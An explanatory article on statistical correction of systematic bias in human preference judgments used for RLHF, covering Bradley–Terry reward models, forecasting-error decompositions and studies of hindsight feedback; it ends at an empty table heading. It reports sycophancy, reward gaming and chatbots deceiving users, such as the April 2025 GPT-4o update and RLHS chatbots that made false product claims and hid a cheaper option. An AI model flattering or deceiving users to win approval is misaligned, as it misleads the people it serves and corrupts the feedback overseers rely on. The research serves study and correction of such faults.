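# Statistically correcting systematic bias in the human preference judgments used to train AI

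## How human judgments become a training signal, and where systematic error enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot define in a formula and mostly have to ask people about, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply to an angry customer strikes the right tone. Some errors in these judgments are random, but others consistently favor certain kinds of answers, such as longer ones or ones that agree with the user. A model trained on the judgments learns these biases too. Statistical correction attempts to estimate the biases and remove them.

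Forecasting researchers have studied this problem for decades in human judges whose predictions err in consistent directions, and they have developed several ways to correct those predictions afterward. Whether these corrections carry over to AI depends on how the training works.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, but it is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book* (2026), places it beside training on example answers and training on tasks that a program can check. Developers still pay for human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs for which the company engages workers.

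### From two answers to a trained model

The standard method comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them write good answers to sample prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, before collecting any comparisons between answers.

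In the simplest form of comparison, a person sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The person is the judge, and the recorded choice is a preference label. A label carries little information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly discard this rating and keep only the choice.

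Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a numerical score for any answer to any prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that judges chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. A trained reward model can score answers that no person has read, which is why developers build one.

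In the last step, the model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human labels). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

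The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. In the comparison and reward steps, the judges' choices are the only evidence of quality. If judges prefer an answer for a bad reason, nothing in the labels distinguishes that reason from a good one. For example, a judge may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a known weakness of such data.

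### The Bradley–Terry model

To get scores out of choices, one needs an assumption about how choices depend on scores. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer i the score r(i) and answer j the score r(j). The probability that a judge prefers i to j is then

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give i a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives it 73%, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. The difference is called the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that i wins divided by the chance that it loses.

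Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs where the model disagrees with the judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is an old method, and statisticians understand well how biased data affects it.

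The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A judge who is too generous to all answers equally therefore doesn't bias the comparison. An error biases it only if it affects one answer's score more than the other's.

Length is a simple example of a cue, an observable feature of an answer that may influence the judge. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and the extra length adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge picks it. The longer answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. If the shorter answer is better by 1 on the log-odds scale, it wins 65% of the time instead of the 73% it should. If it is better by only 0.3, the longer, worse answer wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. A modest bias therefore mostly distorts comparisons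 between answers of similar quality, and two answers from the same model are often similar in quality.

The figure of 0.4 is hypothetical but not unreasonable. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts in which the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open datasets, though some of those longer answers were presumably better.

### What more labels do, and what they leave alone

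Noise is error with no consistent direction. A judge may misread a line, be tired, or find two answers so alike that the choice is random. Another judge, or the same one on another day, may err the other way. Systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction from case to case.

Averaging reduces noise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that in OpenAI's early work on summaries, a single hired judge agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three judges agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for further improvement. Collecting more labels also helps. In a synthetic test for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a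 slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noise probably just increases the number of labels needed.

Bias remains however many labels are collected. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and an analyst estimates the effect of length, in log-odds, from such pairs. With 100 labels the 95% margin of error is about 0.4, so the effect could be mistaken for zero. With 10,000 labels the margin is 0.04. With a million it is 0.004, and the reward model has learned very precisely how much judges overrate length. Majority voting amplifies the bias. If three independent judges with the same lean vote on each pair, the longer answer wins the majority in about 65% of pairs, and with 101 judges it wins in about 98%.

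Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They assumed unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything, which removes noise from the problem. If judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement with a mistaken user exactly when the judges' average log-odds do. The same algebra would apply to length or any other yes-or-no cue.

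Averaging reduces noise fully only if the judges err independently, and people who work for one vendor under the same instructions may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 judges in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent judges. In their example of a shared shift, a fifth of the labels come from judges under strain, which moves those judges' choices by 15 percentage points. An even chance then becomes 53%, a change of about 0.12 in log-odds, whether or not the judges are correlated. Both examples are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF judges.

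The usual test of a reward model does not expose this bias, because it checks whether the model predicts labels held back from training, and those labels come from the same judges. If judges choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a reward model that favors length predicts their choices 60% of the time on such pairs, while one that ignores length is right only half of the time, so the biased model scores higher. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers on RLHF for language models, warns against judging a model with the same group of people who trained it. Using new judges only partly solves the problem. Ouyang and colleagues tried contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred the trained model at about the same rate as the original group did. That is good evidence that the model had not overfitted to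 a few individuals' quirks, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that both groups share.

The last step of RLHF can then amplify any bias the reward model has learned. In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, that they are equally good, and that long ones get an undeserved 0.4 in extra reward. With β = 1, 60% of the answers come out long, which is also how often the judges prefer long answers. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, 88% do. Real training only approximates this solution, so the exact percentages mean little, but a small bias in the labels clearly matters more when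 developers optimise harder.

### The parallel with forecasting

Someone comparing two chatbot answers makes a judgment much as a sales manager does when predicting next month's sales. The manager weighs cues, such as last month's sales and a planned price cut, in a way that may be hard to put into words. The resulting judgment is supposed to track a target, which forecasting researchers call the criterion. Managers can give too much weight to a price cut, and people judging chatbot answers can do the same with length.

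| | Sales forecasting | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | the manager | the person comparing answers |
| Cue | a planned price cut | the length of an answer |
| Judgment | the forecast | a preference label or a rating |
| Criterion | next month's sales | the quality of the answer, once someone has settled what that means |
| Outcome | the sales figure, a month later | often none |

The parallel is weakest in the bottom row. The firm gets its sales figure every month and can see how far off the manager was, and in which direction, but a developer with a preference label typically gets no later result to check the label against.

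Forecasting research offers three tools. Error decomposition compares past judgments with outcomes and splits the average squared error into parts that show how much is bias and how much is noise. Optimal linear correction, a method of the econometrician Henri Theil, regresses past outcomes on past judgments and replaces each new judgment with the regression's prediction. Judgmental bootstrapping fits a regression that predicts a judge's past judgments from the cues available to the judge, then uses the regression in the judge's place. It needs no outcome data and is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap.

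### An invented example: the support assistant

All the figures in this example are fictitious. A software company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' technical questions. Each user rates the answer from 0 to 10 as soon as it arrives. A week later, after trying the advice, the user rates the same answer again.

| | Immediate rating | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 |

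The correlation between the two ratings is 0.5. Half of the answers are long and half are short. The immediate ratings average 8 for long answers and 6 for short ones.

Here the immediate rating is the judgment, the later rating serves as the outcome, and length is the cue. Ratings are easier to do arithmetic with than choices, and the company could turn them into preference labels by pairing a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same question. Length is correlated with the immediate ratings. Each group's average is 1 point from the overall mean, which accounts for a quarter of the variance (1 squared out of 2 squared). This doesn't prove bias, because the extra length may come from including the step that fixes the problem. Users were right to favour the long answers if those answers still lead by 2 points after a week, but were misled by length if the lead has gone.

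## What a preference judgment can be wrong about

In the support-assistant example, the company used ratings given a week later to judge whether users had been right to favour long answers. It could have chosen a different standard. Suppose a customer asks why their files won't sync, and the assistant recommends clearing the cache. An engineer can test whether that fixes the fault, and the company can check the ticket log to see whether the customer wrote in again. The customer can rate the answer a second time, a senior colleague can grade it, or the company can ask the customer to think for ten minutes before rating it at all. These checks will sometimes give different results, because advice that fixes the usual fault won't help a customer with an unusual one.

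A bias therefore has no size until someone names the criterion. For length,

bias towards long answers = (lead of long answers in the judgments) − (lead of long answers in the criterion)

In their immediate ratings, users rated long answers 2 points higher than short ones. If a senior engineer using the same scale rates them 3 points higher, the bias is −1, and users have been undervaluing length.

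| Criterion | What it measures | What it costs | How it can be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Whether a claim is true or a program runs | Little if software can check it, hours if a person must trace sources | It covers only what someone can check, so a correct but useless answer does well |
| A later result | What happened after the user acted | Waiting, and keeping track of users | Luck and outside causes affect it, and some users never report back |
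| The user's judgment in hindsight | Satisfaction once the result is known | A second survey | Users blame or credit the advice for luck, and may never learn of a better option |
| An expert's judgment | Quality as a trained person sees it | Expert pay | Experts can share a blind spot, and may not know the user's situation |
| The user's judgment after longer thought | What the same person concludes with more time | Minutes or hours per label | The person keeps the same prejudices and often the same missing information |

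Later results are the hardest of these to collect, so developers often use behaviour that might indicate them instead. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours at different time horizons, partly so that developers can notice when a policy is gaming one of them. But behaviour is ambiguous, since a customer who never writes in again may have fixed the problem or given up.

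### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

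Before release, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

Nothing suggests that the clicks inaccurately recorded what users liked. OpenAI had measured users' approval in the moment, but afterwards it judged the model by what its experts had sensed and by its written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By August it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. It is unclear how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI called its account an early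 assessment and did not report a separate measurement of their effect.

Two outside guesses about the cause of sycophancy would call for different remedies. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, suspected that flattering answers win a single side-by-side comparison but become unbearable when every answer flatters. If so, better judges wouldn't help much, because the fault doesn't show in any one pair. The newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Having someone else label them might then help, because a stranger has less reason to enjoy praise for the user's business plan, though a stranger also knows less about what the user needed.

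### Giving judges more time

One remedy for hasty approval is to have people think longer, but that takes too much time to do for millions of judgments. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) give the example of a video lecture that looks useful until five hours of fact-checking reveal that it is full of errors. They hoped to get most of the benefit of slow judgments by collecting a few of them along with many quick ones, then training an algorithm to predict the slow ones.

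More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments. In one task they gave the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true. They had 15 seconds to answer, then another minute to revise, and then another three minutes. In the other task they judged politicians' claims using a search engine and had up to eight minutes. Their answers were checked against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, which Evans and colleagues described as especially slow expert judgments. The facts used to check people's judgments are often expert opinions that people have agreed to accept.

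To test how well the scheme works with few slow judgments, the researchers hid the slow judgment for 97% of the question-and-person pairs in the training data. On the estimation questions, this raised a simple regression's mean squared error in predicting slow judgments from 0.098 to 0.114. Always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.138, so the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing. On the political claims, the regression barely beat guessing even with all the data (0.123 against 0.137).

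Evans and colleagues considered the dataset a poor test of their idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and they couldn't tell differences between people from noise. The dataset also had too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. Ought, which worked with the Oxford team, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

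One of their baselines predicted that each person would give the correct answer with full confidence. Its error on the estimation questions was 0.216, far worse than guessing 50%, because even after four minutes people hedged and some were wrong. A model trained to match considered judgment is therefore being trained to predict something different from the truth.

### Feedback in hindsight

Extra time is of little use to a judge who has no way to find out more, and experiments on human advice suggest that feedback on results is one such way. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who got no feedback after each decision tended to trust advisers who shared their biases, while those who got feedback trusted advisers according to how informative they were.

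Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied a similar idea to chatbots. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot says that the cheapest set has it. The delighted shopper gives an excellent rating, but that rating depends on a prediction about the television that the chatbot supplied. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not its claims are true.

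The theory distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the user's utility, the total reward from everything the user does after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less.

foresight value = average of U over the states of the world that the user believes in after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U over the states that a world model predicts

A world model here is an AI model that predicts what happens next. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes. If the world model never sees the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

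They also proved a limit on the error in comparing two conversations when a judge sees only N steps of consequences. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards vary within a range R, the error is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 if the judge sees no consequences, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on utility, so it covers errors from a short horizon but not other biases, such as a preference for length.

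For the experiments, Liang and colleagues built three consultancy tasks, in which a chatbot advised a user on products, restaurants or online courses. Every case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the user had to ask for them. A user who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

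Most of the users were simulated. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, worked out what happened after the purchase and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these choices per task. Some were trained on choices the model made right after the conversations, and others on choices it made after seeing whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

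With immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One shopping chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no utility score is lower than −1 and only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. The version trained on labels given in hindsight had lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a utility of 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. A chatbot trained with hindsight labels only on shopping also did better on an outside test of false statements, averaging 0.50 against 0.43 for one trained on immediate labels.

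In the human study, each of 200 people received one of ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance by one of the two trained models. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

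| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Buyers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly equal, with the worse one, which was trained on immediate feedback, slightly ahead. Its ratings fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought, while the other chatbot's hardly changed. The worse chatbot's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with utility.

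This is strong evidence that people reward false claims they cannot check. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, because the typical participant finished in five minutes, nobody actually used a television, and the hindsight consisted of one disclosed fact. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for tracking how users' evaluations change over longer periods, which is slower and raises privacy problems.

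### Can a simulated outcome replace a real one?

Waiting for real results is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect data is unethical. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results can be enough. The world model will make mistakes, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving anyone. As a test, they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own underlying model. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

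The argument works for lying, but the simulated outcomes may still be inaccurate. The chatbot still influences what the user does, and the world model may be more wrong about some actions than others. Suppose it predicts that everyone who joins a gym keeps going. A chatbot trained on those predictions will learn to recommend membership too often, even if it describes the gym honestly. The shopping task hardly tests for this, because the product's details determine whether it meets the requirement. Predicting whether a career change will make someone happy is much harder, and the paper acknowledges that long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulation.

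The AI judge is another possible source of error. Its choices matched the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. The same model also played the customer and predicted the outcomes, so an error common to all three roles could go unnoticed in training.

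### Good advice followed by bad luck

Real outcomes can also mislead, because a patient can die after a doctor recommends an operation with good odds, and a reckless investment tip can make money. People who know the result tend to show what psychologists call outcome bias, judging the decision by how it turned out even when they have all the information the decision-maker had.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a man with chest pain whose doctor chose a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said the outcome shouldn't count, and those seven showed the bias anyway.

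That experiment had only 20 participants, but later studies have found similar results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave 692 people one version each and found that ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but even among the 44 who disagreed, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, contains a similar gap, with averages of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

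Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely all along, and that people are largely unaware of this. Telling judges to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. Self-interest can also distort hindsight. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) considers students who rate a teacher after learning their grades, and uses the grades, which the university knows, to correct the ratings.

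But outcomes are often legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reveal that a decision-maker knew something the judge didn't, and that people learn the odds from repeated results. Both points apply to AI advice, where a judge rarely knows how likely an answer was to work.

Over many cases, luck mostly behaves like noise. Suppose one piece of advice works 92% of the time and another 80%, and judges consider only the results, choosing at random when they are equal. The better advice wins 56% of comparisons. This signal is weak but correct on average, and more labels will make it clear.

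Rare disasters are an exception. Suppose insurance costs $200 a year, and each year one in a hundred uninsured households loses $50,000. Going without insurance costs $500 a year on average, so insuring is better advice for anyone who cares about the average. But a judge who compares results will prefer the advice to skip insurance 99 times out of 100. Collecting more labels only makes that preference more certain, because a label records which answer did better but not by how much. A company that recorded the losses in dollars could average them and reach the right conclusion, if it had data on enough households to include the disasters.

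### The answer that nobody tried

A user who gets two answers can usually follow only one. If one answer suggests clearing the cache and that fixes a sync problem, nobody finds out whether the other answer would have fixed it faster.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback presented the $950 one as the only match. The customer bought it and got the racks. That outcome doesn't reveal the $180 overpayment, so hindsight feedback gives no basis for penalising the omission. The researchers also tried full hindsight, which shows the judge the details of every option, but real customers seldom have that information.

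Simulation has the advantage of producing an outcome for each of the two answers, but luck affects both outcomes. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people learned what a gambler would have won from the option he turned down. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 5 points higher when the rejected option had turned out worse.

With real users, the practical solution is to choose at random which answer to show. The support company could give half of its customers a long answer and half a short one, then compare the ratings a week later. With 500 replies in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about a quarter of a point. The difference measures how much length helps on average, which the company needs to know to measure a bias towards length, though it can't identify which answer was better for any one customer. The company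 can also use such records to regress outcomes on judgments.

If a company doesn't randomise which answers it shows, its records can be misleading. If it shows only answers that its reward model scores highly, it will collect no outcomes for good answers that the model wrongly scores low. Customers who reply after a week may also differ from those who don't, and randomising the answers does not fix that.

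### Matters of taste

Suppose a woman asks for a birthday poem for her father and picks the longer of two because she likes long poems. There is no hidden fact about which poem is better for her, so her preference may be the criterion. Correcting for length would take away something she wanted.

Her label can still mislead a developer who uses it to predict what other people want. Taste also depends on the period considered, as Piper's guess about flattery illustrates. A joke that wins every comparison may annoy people by the tenth conversation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) asks developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Developers cannot answer those questions by collecting more labels, and two developers with identical data could reasonably answer them differently.

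A judge may also have no settled preference to record. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people give answers without holding real opinions, form preferences on the spot from the context, and understand the same question in different ways. They argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI. A developer can check for an unsettled preference by showing the woman the poems again in the opposite order. If she now picks the other one, her first choice was at least partly a response to the order. If she picks the same one every time, her preference is stable, but it may still be a poor guide to what she would want on reflection. Without an agreed criterion, a developer can find inconsistencies but can't directly measure a bias that every judge shares.

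## Splitting the error into bias and noise

The support company has chosen the rating given a week later as its criterion, so it can measure how wrong the immediate ratings were. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two ratings of each answer. For the company, this comes to 5. The company can't tell from that number alone how much of the error is bias and how much is noise.

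### Theil's decomposition

Theil split the mean squared error into three terms. With SD for standard deviation and r for the correlation between judgments and outcomes,

mean squared error = (mean of judgments − mean of outcomes)² + (SD of judgments − r × SD of outcomes)² + (1 − r²) × (SD of outcomes)²

The algebra is short. The mean squared error equals the squared difference between the means plus the variance of the individual differences, and the last two terms are that variance rearranged. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, calls the terms mean bias, regression bias and random error. For the support company they are

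(7 − 6)² + (2 − 0.5 × 2)² + (1 − 0.5²) × 2² = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5

Mean bias is the simplest term, and it arises here because users rate answers 1 point too high on average. Regression bias concerns the spread of the ratings. The immediate ratings correlate only 0.5 with the ratings users give a week later, so they should vary half as much as the later ratings, but they vary just as much. Users who first give a 9 later give a 7 on average, while those who first give a 3 later give a 4. The third term is the part of the later ratings that no straight line through the immediate ones can predict. A straight-line correction removes the first two terms, which make up two fifths of the company's error.

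Total error does not show how the error divides between bias and noise. Two of Blanc's example forecasts have the same mean squared error, 0.475, but the error is entirely random in one and 40% regression bias in the other.

The names of the terms can mislead, however, because noise in the judgments also inflates the regression bias. Suppose users had no systematic bias, and each immediate rating equalled the later one plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error would be 4, all of it noise, but Theil's formula would put 2 under regression bias and 2 under random error. A straight-line correction would still halve the error by pulling extreme ratings towards the middle. Averaging two independent users' ratings would also halve it.

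The error that the formula labels random can also contain bias. Suppose that after a week, long answers have lost their lead, so that long and short answers both average 6. The best straight-line correction still leaves the predictions half a point too high for long answers and half a point too low for short ones. This consistent error makes up 0.25 of the 3 points labeled random. Blanc notes that Theil's method can identify only two specific linear biases.

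### Bias, information and noise

Theil's third term also combines error from a judge's noise with error from facts the judge could not have known. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate the two for probability forecasts with their BIN model.

They explain the idea with coins. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first result will say 0% or 50%, and this variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any flip, which is bias. A third forecaster hears two results without realising that one comes from an unrelated coin, and says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, but two thirds of the variance is noise because it has nothing to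 do with the outcome.

In the model, a real event happens if a hypothetical quantity Z is above zero. Z is the sum of every relevant signal, scaled to have a variance of 1. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z, called X here.

bias = average of X − average of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything, and noise has no upper limit. The forecaster then converts X into a probability without allowing for personal bias or noise. The model needs this last assumption because forecasters who knew how noisy they were and adjusted for it would make forecasts that looked exactly like those of less informed people with no noise. Satopää and colleagues also assume that X and Z follow normal distributions, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that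 events are independent and share one base rate.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial on probability and some to teams. Each year they also moved the top 2%, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Each comparison covers 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions, with forecasts from 30 days before the answer was known. The measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

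| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Reduction from less bias | Reduction from more information | Reduction from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained forecasters, alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The percentages are relative to the model's estimated score for the first group. Noise reduction is the largest contributor in every row. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, this surprised the researchers, because the project's designers had expected bias to be easier to improve than noise or information. The tutorial warned people about biases such as ignoring base rates, yet nearly all of its estimated benefit came from lower noise. Compared with untrained individuals,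 superforecasters had about a quarter of the noise (0.28 against 1.02) and nearly twice the information (0.60 against 0.32). Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, and eliminating bias would cut it by about a quarter.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, later applied the model to crowds and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, averaging improved the Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise but worsened it by about 0.02 through added bias and lost information. The bias arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. If an event is nearly certain, forecasts have more room to be too low than too high, so the average drifts towards 50%. Averaging on a scale without end points, then converting back, avoided nearly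 all of this bias. The same bias can arise on a scale from 0 to 10, where users can underrate a perfect answer but can't overrate it. Averaging loses information when one forecaster knows something the others don't, because their forecasts dilute that knowledge.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) have since applied the model to AI forecasters in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of one language model to predict news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. Two copies ended up with almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, down from 0.1861 before training. The researchers estimate that the first improved mainly by gaining information, while lower noise played a much larger part in the second's improvement. People who act on a single forecast need low noise, while those who can average many forecasts can tolerate noise if bias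 is low.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody can directly observe bias, information or noise in this model. Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, a forum discussion of the research, relays one reader's objection that the researchers assume their model is correct and then use it to deduce quantities they can't measure. Other posts point out that the equations depend on the normal distribution and that the tournament data were already several years old. Satopää and colleagues concede that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

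In reply, they simulated 1,000 datasets with known values and recovered those values fairly accurately. Moderate departures from normality and independence had little effect on accuracy. On the tournament data, versions of the model without a bias or noise term predicted new cases less well. They also ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. In one condition the researchers misreported a few moves at random, and in another they only changed cooperation to betrayal. The model's estimates matched these changes.

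The pilot is the most persuasive of these, because simulations mainly show that the method works when the model is roughly right. The model fits the tournament data poorly in places. The published estimates for untrained individuals imply a Brier score of about 0.25, but their actual score was 0.19. The implied gap between them and the superforecasters is 0.12, close to the actual gap of 0.11, so the comparisons between groups look more reliable than the estimates for any one group.

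The model is also difficult to apply to preference data because it gives each group a single bias, averaged over all questions. Satopää and colleagues therefore arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and bias meant expecting too much or too little change. Forecasters who always overestimated the chance of a war and underestimated the chance of a treaty could have no bias by this definition. The model would count their error as noise, even though averaging a thousand such forecasters wouldn't remove it.

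A bias towards long answers could disappear in the same way. If an analyst asks for the probability that the first answer is better and shows the answers in random order, the bias raises the probability in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. It shows up as bias only if the analyst asks whether the longer answer is better, so the analyst must already suspect length to find it. This was probably a smaller problem in the tournament, because averaging the forecasts removed much of the error classified as noise, and averaging can't remove errors that forecasters share.

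### Measuring noise without a criterion

Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing any outcomes, by having people judge the same answer more than once. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide it into three kinds. Level noise is variation in how generous judges are overall. Pattern noise is variation in which cases they favour, as when one engineer likes step-by-step instructions and another likes brevity. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's verdict on the same case, such as between morning and afternoon.

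| Method | What it needs | What it separates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
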